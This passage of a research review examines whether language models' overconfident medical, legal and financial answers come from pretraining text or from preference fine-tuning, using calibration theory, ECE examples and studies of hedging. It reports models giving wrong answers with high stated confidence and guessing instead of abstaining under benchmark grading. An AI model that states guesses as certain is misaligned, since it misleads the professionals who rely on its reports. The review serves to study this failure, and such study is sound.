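# Where overconfident professional answers from language models come from: pretraining text or preference fine-tuning

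## The two explanations and how overconfidence is measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, selecting each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. People now ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, medical, legal and financial questions. A model is overconfident when its certainty, expressed in those probabilities or in its wording, exceeds the share of its answers that are right. Researchers disagree about where the excess certainty comes from. Some attribute it to the text on which developers first train a model, such as textbooks, exam keys, court judgments and forum posts. Others attribute it to the later training that makes the model an assistant, much of which steers it toward answers that people prefer.

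Early in 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three consumer systems on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law. The systems were ChatGPT, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the search-backed Perplexity. On basic topics such as offer and acceptance, accuracy was 80% to 100%. Ten scenarios covered specific relief and a 2018 change to the rules on specific performance, a court order that makes a party carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian courts used to grant it at their discretion, but the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act, 2018 moved it toward a statutory right with exceptions. On these ten scenarios, accuracy fell to 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied the old rule, and its average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Across all 60 scenarios, 31.7% of Meta AI's verdicts were wrong and came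 with a confidence of 9 or 10.

John and colleagues suspect that this certainty comes from the training text, where decades of judgments under the old rule outweigh a recent statute. They call this bias "precedent overfitting". They could not look inside the systems, so this remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis explains the wrong rule better than the stated confidence of 9 out of 10, since a model could prefer the old rule and still report doubt. They concede that the prompt may also have raised the stated confidence, because it told each system to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict.

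### How a chat model is trained

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict each token in web pages, books and forum threads from the tokens before it. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no fixed role. After a bar-exam question, it may write an answer, the next question, or a student's plea for help.

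In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which follows pretraining, developers collect questions with exemplary answers and train the base model to imitate the answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller, its examples are much more alike, and nearly all of them show an assistant answering.

Preference fine-tuning then changes the training objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same question, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods favor true answers only to the extent that raters can recognize the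 truth and care about it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a math solution matches the answer key. Some open models, including the OLMo 2 series, have public checkpoints after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, so researchers can see what each step changed.

Post-training is everything after pretraining, and a chat-tuned model is a base model that has gone through it. Preference fine-tuning is only one part of post-training, and studies disagree about which part harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning the base model LLaMA-7B on machine-written instructions and answers made its calibration worse, and that adding RLHF did no significant further harm.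 In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three relatives of Mistral-7B and got nearly the opposite result. The base model and the version with only SFT were better calibrated than the version with DPO added, which was badly calibrated. The conflict may be partly due to method. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, and their own SFT runs show that LoRA limits the harm.

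Post-training methods can affect confidence differently even within one model family. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one chat-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mixture of math problems by SFT, by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and by distillation from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, the model's internal confidence before it began to reason ranked problems by difficulty worse than chance. But its confidence over finished solutions became informative. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of the sampled solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the SFT copy's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. Because the starting model had already been post-trained, the experiment doesn't show how the step from base to chat model affects confidence. The results do suggest that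 a claim that post-training causes overconfidence should specify the training method and the confidence measure.

### Three forms of overconfidence

A model can be overconfident by assigning too high a probability to its answers. On a multiple-choice question, researchers measure its confidence as the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D. On an open question, they usually average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Chatbot users almost never see these numbers.

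A model can sound too sure by leaving out a hedge ("may", "I think") where one belongs, adding a booster ("certainly"), or giving too high a number, such as 95%, when asked how confident it is. That number, called verbalized confidence, is the easiest of these to measure, and it tracks the model's internal probabilities only loosely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two across 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across questions. Missing hedges are harder to score, but some questions make it possible. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes puzzles whose clues leave several possibilities open, so that only an answer with "might" in it is correct. Qwen3-4B gave a definite answer on 33 of 300 such puzzles.

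A model can also answer when it should abstain. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as a hallucination. Some models still picked wrong options with high confidence. The test is a little unfair, because a doctor who sees that the right diagnosis is missing would say "none of these" rather than "insufficient information". Still, the other options are all wrong, and picking one with high confidence is a failure that matters in a clinic.

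Ordinary tests seldom detect this third failure because they don't penalize it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a point by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, found that no model ever abstained and that 120 of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. That audit also gave no credit for abstaining, so it is weak evidence of what the models would do if abstaining were rewarded.

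A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A model can have calibrated probabilities and still sound certain in every reply. Suppose a researcher asks a base model how long a creditor has to sue on some type of debt, and samples ten replies. Six give six years, three give three years and one gives twelve, each in a flat statement such as "The limitation period is six years." The model has put about 60% probability on six years. If, over many questions where the leading answer takes 60% of the samples, that answer is right 60% of the time, the model is calibrated at that confidence level. But its uncertainty appears only as variation between replies, so a user who sees one reply can't tell that other replies would have given different periods.

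Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in roughly this way, grouping sampled answers by meaning, and found that ordinary pretraining produces calibrated base models, even with a billion parameters or fewer. A base model can therefore be well calibrated and still give flatly worded answers, so evidence about its calibration does not settle how it words them.

Resampling is also a practical way to tell unhedged wording from inflated probabilities. If only the wording is overconfident, repeated samples will disagree, but if the probabilities themselves are too high, the model will repeat the same wrong answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) applied this test to finance questions, asking each one eight times. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples 5% of the time, Gemma-2-9B 14% and Qwen3-8B 19%, and a bank that relied on repeated sampling to catch errors would miss these.

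### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m, $|B_m|$ is their number, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

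Take a model that answers 100 bar-exam questions. It answers 60 of them at a confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. It answers the other 40 at 0.60 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gap is 0.20 in the upper bin and nothing in the lower one:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{60}{100}\,|0.75 - 0.95| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.12$$

The model is well calibrated where it is unsure and overconfident where it is sure, but the ECE of 0.12 combines the two. The ECE also does not show the direction of the error. If the model had answered the 60 questions at 0.55 and still got 45 right, it would be underconfident, but the gap would again be 0.20 and the ECE 0.12. A low ECE also does not make confidence useful. This model gets 69 questions right in all, so if it reported 0.69 on every question its ECE would be zero, but a lawyer could not use its confidence to decide which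 answers to check.

For professional use, a count of confident errors is often closer to what people worry about. Tahermazandarani and colleagues define the unsafe confident error rate as the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence at or above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the bar-exam model's rate is 15%, because 15 of its 100 answers are wrong with a confidence of 0.95.

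Studies also differ in what they put into the formula. Most use only the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, include the probabilities of all four options on each question. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons are safest between models that the same researchers tested in the same way.

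### The explanations at their strongest

People mostly write professional text when they know the answer. Exam keys don't include "unsure", court judgments end in an order, and forum users who have no idea tend not to post. On the pretraining explanation, a model that learns to continue such text learns firmness as part of a legal or medical answer, so no later stage has to add it. The model may also learn how people talk about confidence without learning the judgment behind it.

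The best evidence for that last idea comes from Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They asked models with public training data to answer questions and state their confidence. For each answer, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled only a request for confidence. They then used the model's gradients to estimate which set influenced the stated confidence more. For OLMo2-13B, the documents about confidence were more often the stronger influence, with a content-to-confidence ratio of 0.78. More than half of the single most influential documents for that model were pretraining texts about confidence that were unrelated to the question. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the documents related to the question were more often the stronger influence, with a ratio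 of 1.42. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that gradient similarity is a noisy substitute for retraining a model without the documents. The result shows that a model can copy the language of certainty, but how often models do so is still unknown.

The post-training explanation starts from the observation that base models are often fairly well calibrated. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) state it most strongly in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five base models and their chat-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of 0.95 or more. The base models made 38 to 104 such errors each, and the chat-tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. In 68.4% of the chat-tuned models' confident errors, repeated sampling gave the same invented name again. These were trivia questions, and the chat-tuned versions were also about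 eight to eleven points less accurate, so more than confidence changed. But in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) saw confidence rise in three other pairs of models with little change in accuracy.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method for correcting overconfidence, supports the same conclusion. It fed answers from chat-tuned models into the corresponding base models and used the base model's probability for each answer as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031. If the overconfidence had come from pretraining, using the base model's probabilities should not have removed most of it. On Natural Questions, a harder set, ECE fell only from 0.453 to 0.246, so much of the error remained, at least when the base model judged answers it did not write.

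Fine-tuning could cause overconfidence in several ways. Raters may prefer confident answers, and reward models may learn that preference. SFT may also teach a model to answer questions whose answers it never learned. Huang and colleagues' comparison of the pretrained and final models is not enough to show that preference fine-tuning in particular is to blame, because SFT takes place between the two.

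The two explanations can also be combined. Pretraining text includes many styles, such as those of cautious specialists, exam answer keys, salesmen and forum posters who are often wrong. A base model can imitate any of these styles, depending on the prompt. Post-training makes one of them the default. On this account, the confident tone comes from pretraining text, and post-training makes it consistent. Different examples and raters could have made the specialist's caution the default instead.

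If that is right, some of the base model's ability to express doubt should survive tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers found a direction in the internal activations of base models that corresponds to confidence, then added or subtracted it inside the chat-tuned versions. This shifted the confidence that the chat-tuned models stated in all three model families. The signal was still there after tuning, and the chat-tuned models may fail to use it when they write out a number. The test covered only stated numbers, so it doesn't show that the same is true of hedges in ordinary prose.

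### What each explanation predicts

The three accounts predict the same behavior in a finished chatbot, so examples like the Indian one cannot decide between them. Their predictions differ for models that the public rarely uses, such as the base model and the domain-adapted model, a general model that developers have trained further on medical, legal or financial material.

| | Base models | Chat-tuned models | Models with extra professional training |
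|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text is the source | Overconfident already on professional questions; firm wording wherever the prompt looks like an exam or textbook; few admissions of ignorance | About as overconfident as their base models | More raw professional text brings firmer wording, and worse calibration where the text is one-sided or out of date |
| Post-training is the source | Probabilities close to accuracy | Probabilities and stated confidence well above accuracy; fewer abstentions; the gap opens at an identifiable stage | Raw text does little harm; question-answer pairs with one definite answer each act like SFT and do more |
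| Pretraining supplies the voices, post-training selects | Probabilities close to accuracy; wording firm or hedged according to the prompt | One voice everywhere, as sure as the examples and raters made it; a signal of doubt survives inside | Raw text changes the stock of voices and shows up mainly after later tuning; question-answer pairs act at once |

A calibrated base model is strong evidence against the pretraining explanation for answer probabilities. It is only weak evidence about wording, because the model that gave the unhedged replies about the limitation period had perfectly calibrated probabilities. Conversely, a chat-tuned model might hedge and abstain more often than its base model while its probabilities become less well calibrated. That would support the post-training explanation for probabilities but contradict it for wording and abstention.

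Confidence of wording is hard to test in base models because they have no default style. Researchers usually prompt them with a few solved exam questions, whose answers are short and confident, and the models answer in the same style. Their confident wording may therefore reflect the prompt more than any general tendency in the pretraining text.

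## What the training objectives predict

Each stage of training optimizes an objective, so we can work out in theory how the best model for that objective would handle uncertainty. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text, while most later objectives are optimized when the model settles on one answer. This favors post-training as the explanation for inflated probabilities. However, pretraining can still produce false answers in a firm tone, and theorists have given two reasons to expect this.

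### Why pretraining tends toward calibration

Suppose that on a large group of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss with a crude rule: whenever the leading answer has 70%, scale down every phrasing of it until the total is 60%, and scale up everything else from 30% to 40%. Where the leading answer is right, the loss rises by ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.154. Where it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.288. Over the whole group, the average change is

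$$0.60 \times 0.154 - 0.40 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

so the rule is worth learning. Once confidence and accuracy agree at 60%, no further rescaling of this kind helps.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues proved a general version of this. They start from a function B that sorts replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" land in one class. The model's confidence on question x, written $c_x$, is the total probability of all replies in its most probable class, $k^*$. The adjustments they consider multiply the probability of those replies by a factor that depends only on the confidence:

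$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c_x)\,\mathbf{1}[B(z)=k^*]\bigr)$$

Here z is a reply, the indicator is 1 for replies in the leading class and 0 otherwise, and τ is any function that assigns each confidence level an adjustment between −1 and 1. A model is locally loss-optimal when no choice of τ lowers its average loss. The theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. A model that nearly meets one condition also nearly meets the other.

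The theorem links two properties but doesn't show that real models have either. Showing that takes two more steps, which the paper proves only in part. One is the assumption that pretraining makes every easy improvement. This is plausible because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

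The other step concerns writing one token at a time. To lower its chance of ending up with a Paris-type answer, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, so it needs a usable estimate of where its reply is heading before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit could make the adjustment if the model had such estimates at every point in the reply, but they did not prove that training finds the circuit.

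The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining text, because the loss compares the model with that text and not with the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues say this is why miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. The "precedent overfitting" that John and colleagues suspect would be the same kind of failure. If 70% of the passages on specific performance state the old Indian rule as current law, and nothing marks them as out of date, the loss is lowest when the model puts about 70% on the old rule, even though that answer is now always wrong. This is the best theoretical case for attributing a confident wrong answer in a professional field to pretraining text. But it applies only where the text heavily favors the wrong answer, and it limits the model's confidence in that answer to roughly the share of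 the text that is wrong.

A model that is well calibrated over all questions could also be overconfident in one field if it were underconfident in another. Under the theory, a model can be calibrated in each field separately if it can tell the fields apart, and any capable model can tell a contract-law question from a trivia question. Recognizing that a question falls under a recently amended section is harder, so a model may be calibrated on contract law as a whole and still overconfident on such questions.

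### Tests on base and chat-tuned models

The theory covers base models that answer directly. It guarantees nothing about models after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because those methods don't use the pretraining loss. It also doesn't cover models that reason step by step, which usually can't predict their final answer before they have done the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained math problems, one at grade-school level and one mostly at competition level, and two contained factual questions. Each prompt included five solved examples, with answers written as a short phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, step-by-step reasoning. They measured a model's confidence as the share of 50 sampled replies that had the most common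 meaning.

Base models remained well calibrated in nearly all the tests with phrase or sentence answers. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, although earlier studies with multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with scale. Many chat-tuned models were overconfident. On the competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B had calibration errors of 0.02 and 0.03 in the two short styles, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, while the chat-tuned version had errors of about 0.50 and 0.95. An error of 0.95 means that the model gave nearly the same answer every time and was nearly always wrong. The task was unusual because the models had to answer competition problems with no working. An overconfident model's calibration error also can't exceed the share of questions it gets wrong, so hard questions allow the largest errors.

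Step-by-step reasoning made even base models poorly calibrated on the math problems, but it made them underconfident, whereas the pretraining explanation would require overconfidence. On the grade-school problems, the most common final answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but it often had only a weak lead. If 28 samples agree on the right answer and the other 22 give various wrong ones, the model gets the question right with only 56% confidence. Chat-tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on the competition problems.

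The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism directly by training small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to immediately give the answers each model would eventually reach. Models were well calibrated where the adapters could do this well and poorly calibrated where they could not, which was mainly with step-by-step reasoning. The test has only 15 data points from one dataset, but it supports the idea that a model needs an early estimate of its own answer to be well calibrated.

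The Mistral-7B comparison, in which the DPO version was worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions, is the most direct evidence for choosing between the two explanations. The training losses may explain the difference. SFT keeps the pretraining loss, which is proper, meaning that a model minimizes it by reporting its true probabilities. DPO's loss is not proper. But the theory supports good calibration after SFT only on questions like those in the SFT data, and only if training stops before the model overfits, which may explain why Zhu and colleagues found that SFT did harm. The Mistral comparison also covers only one model family and one DPO recipe, and a DPO model could still be calibrated in theory.

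### Why clean text still produces false answers

Calibrated base models make things up, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that they would do so even if every training document were true. Their proof turns generation into classification. Take a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then

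$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of the test set it misclassifies, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each correct one, so |V|/|E| is small too. A calibrated model that can't separate true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones.

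For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The file number of a minor court case is also arbitrary, but a dose calculated from body weight is not, so the bound applies more to invented citations than to bad legal or medical reasoning.

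A calibrated model can make these errors, so they are not overconfidence in the probability sense. If it had no idea of someone's birthday, it would put about 1/365 on each date and then write one down as fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model without such errors would have to be miscalibrated. For example, a lookup table that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a very poor model of the training text. Their result therefore supports the pretraining explanation for false statements presented as fact, but not the idea that pretraining inflates probabilities.

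In the formal setup, the training data contain an answer to a question some of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time. A well-fitted model reproduces roughly that mixture, so if "I don't know" is rare in the training data, it will also be rare in the model's replies.

### When a model treats its own text as evidence

The other argument against pretraining comes from *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, a post on LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers write. In pretraining, the text before each token comes from someone who may know more than the model does. In the post's example, a Princeton physicist in an invented field writes that a method with an invented name is the state of the art. A reader who has never heard of the method can infer that it is probably the best available and that the rest of the document will treat it that way. Language models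 learn to make the same inference because it improves their predictions.

When a model generates text, however, the earlier tokens are its own. If it guessed the name of the method, it will continue as though a physicist had supplied the name.

On this argument, chat tuning makes the problem worse because it trains the model to write like an ideal expert, whose text is the kind that most deserves trust. Experts also rarely say that their previous paragraph was wrong. The post adds a practical reason why tuning doesn't correct the habit. An annotator needs only the truth to write a good answer, but must also find out what the model knows to write a good "I don't know", so expert answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge teach it to bluff.

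The post reports no experiments, and its readers raised fair objections. One pointed out that the physicist might be promoting his own method, which the author accepted as a flaw in the example but not in the argument. Another reader cited a reasoning transcript in which OpenAI's o1 model reached a statement that needed a fact it hadn't worked out, broke off, and went back to derive the fact. Training on checkable answers may therefore weaken the habit, at least in mathematics.

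Some evidence suggests that chat tuning itself contributes to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a result by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that chat-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This difference would not appear if the models treated all earlier text as equally reliable.

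The argument is compatible with calibrated base models because it concerns what happens within a single reply. Across fifty samples, a model may give several answers in the right proportions, yet in each sample go on to defend the answer it started with. This probably matters most in long professional answers, where everything after the first paragraph can depend on a statute the model guessed there.

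### Why ordinary grading favors guessing

After pretraining, developers compare and tune models largely by benchmark scores. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give partial credit. Under the usual grading, a model's best guess has an expected score equal to its probability of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever that probability is above zero.

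A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t), where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. The expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the cost of a wrong answer is 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of a limitation period has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. At 90% its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

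| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some human exams, including NEET, the Indian medical entrance exam, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks do the same and include the confidence threshold for answering in the question.

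Ordinary grading can explain why chat-tuned models rarely abstain. It does not explain inflated probabilities, because a model that guesses when it is only 20% sure can maximize its expected score and still be perfectly calibrated. Grading also influences training only indirectly, unless developers use the grades as the reward, as in RLVR.

### What happens when grades become the reward

Suppose a model can't tell a set of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. The model minimizes the pretraining loss by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, sampling from those probabilities earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always answering A earns 0.60, the highest possible average. Repeated samples from a model that reaches this maximum will all give answer A, which is wrong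 40% of the time.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes a related formal argument that, without a bonus for entropy (spreading probability over several outputs), an optimal model puts probability 1 on a single correct chain of reasoning, and that this extreme certainty carries over to similar questions. The claim about a single chain is a little too strong, since a model that divides its probability among several correct chains earns the same reward. But no model can earn the maximum while it leaves any probability on wrong answers to the training questions, so the objective doesn't reward preserving doubt.

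At least one experiment fits this account. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, raised the probabilities the model gave to its answers and narrowed the average gap in probability between right and wrong ones. However, Li and colleagues found that a Qwen model's confidence in its finished solutions became informative after similar training. The optimum of the training objective shows which way training pushes a model, but not how far a real training run will go.

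### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

Preference fine-tuning deliberately departs from the frequencies in the training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

RLHF and DPO share an underlying objective. It rewards answers that raters prefer and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. DPO turns this into a loss on pairs of answers:

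$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The margin Δ measures how far training has moved the two answers apart. The slope of the loss with respect to that margin is

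$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative at every finite Δ, so the gradient on this pair always pushes toward a wider gap. The push weakens as the gap grows, with σ(−βΔ) falling from 0.5 when βΔ is 0 to 0.27 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5.

Disagreement among raters can stop the widening. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a flat answer to a hedged one, 20% prefer the reverse, and the data include both groups. The opposing gradients balance where σ(βΔ) = 0.8. At that point training has multiplied the odds of the flat answer over the hedged one by $4^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the tuned model produces the flat one 80% of the time at β = 1, 94% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.999% at β = 0.1.

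When raters are unanimous, there is no balance point. This is normal for pairs built from an answer key, where the right answer always wins. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), following earlier work by Azar and colleagues, observes that the ideal gap is then infinite and the probability of the rejected answer goes to zero, whatever the value of β. The same happens when a dataset contains each pair only once, with no contrary vote.

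Training ends long before the gap becomes infinite, and β also affects how fast the gap grows. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains that β multiplies the gradient, so a small β allows a larger final gap but also shrinks each update.

Some other preference losses do have a stopping point. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared error around a fixed target margin. When a pair's margin exceeds the target, training reduces it. The unbounded gap therefore comes from DPO's loss, not from preference learning in general. But IPO's target margin isn't tied to accuracy, so IPO doesn't ensure calibrated probabilities either.

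The preference fine-tuning objective tends to concentrate probability on the answers raters prefer, whatever their wording. When raters prefer cautious answers, the model learns to hedge.

### Why calibrated probabilities do not imply hedged wording

The theory of calibration over meanings doesn't account for hedges. Its function B puts "The limitation period is six years" and "Probably six years, but check the statute" in the same class, so a model gets the same calibration score whichever it writes. Nakkiran and colleagues say they leave verbalized confidence for other work. Kalai and colleagues' analysis includes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They note that reporting a literal probability can sound absurd, as it would if a chatbot said it was 1/365 sure of a birthday.

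Pretraining teaches a model to predict hedges as it does every other word. The loss is lowest when the model writes "may" about as often as human authors do in similar passages, so its hedging matches their habits rather than its own error rate. Its hedging would match its error rate only if authors hedged more where they were more often wrong, and if the model knew about as much as they did. For example, a cardiologist can describe a drug interaction without hedging because she has checked it, but a model that has learned her style and not the fact will state a guess with the same certainty. How much unwarranted certainty a base model learns this way depends on how often professional writers hedge and whether they do so where they are likely to be wrong.

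## How sure professional text sounds, and whether models copy it

The pretraining explanation assumes that professional text sounds sure and that models pick up its tone. Linguists' counts of hedges in professional writing support the first assumption only for some kinds of text. Textbooks and exam keys sound sure, but research articles, radiology reports and answers on technical forums contain a lot of hedging.

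### Research articles

For *Disciplines and Discourses*, the linguist Ken Hyland searched 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight academic fields, for 320 words and phrases that writers use to show their stance or address the reader. He checked each hit in context. The articles averaged 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words.

| Field | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Hedges per booster |
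|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Hedges outnumber boosters in all eight fields. None of them is medicine, law or finance, but biology is close to medicine and has the most hedges per booster. A model that learned its medical tone from journals like these would hedge about once every 74 words.

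Hyland also interviewed researchers about their wording, and they gave reasons that had more to do with readers and editors than with the chance of being wrong. A sociologist described building a façade of authority and said, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say." A biologist said the field discourages people from committing themselves too strongly because their paper may not get published. Physicists and engineers hedge less than sociologists or philosophers. Hyland attributes this to their shared methods and to a preference for keeping the author out of the text so that the results seem to stand alone.

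Hedges in journals therefore don't reliably show which claims are weakly supported. A model that copied them would sound more cautious about marketing than about mechanical engineering, whether or not its engineering answers were more accurate.

### Radiology reports and biomedical papers

For *The BioScope corpus* (2008), Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues had two linguists mark every word that signals uncertainty in more than 20,000 sentences, and a third settle disagreements. They found hedges in 19.4% of the sentences in nine full biology papers, 17.7% in 1,273 abstracts and 13.4% in 1,954 radiology reports. The radiology figure probably understates how much radiologists hedge. Their sentences are much shorter than those in scientific papers, so the same share of hedged sentences means more hedges per word.

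Radiologists often hedge by listing possibilities. A typical report attributes a thickened airway wall to either a viral infection or reactive airways disease. The linguists marked the word "or" as a sign of uncertainty 98% of the time in these reports, against 9% in the abstracts. Radiologists also express different degrees of doubt, and *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* describes software that sorts radiology findings into five levels of certainty.

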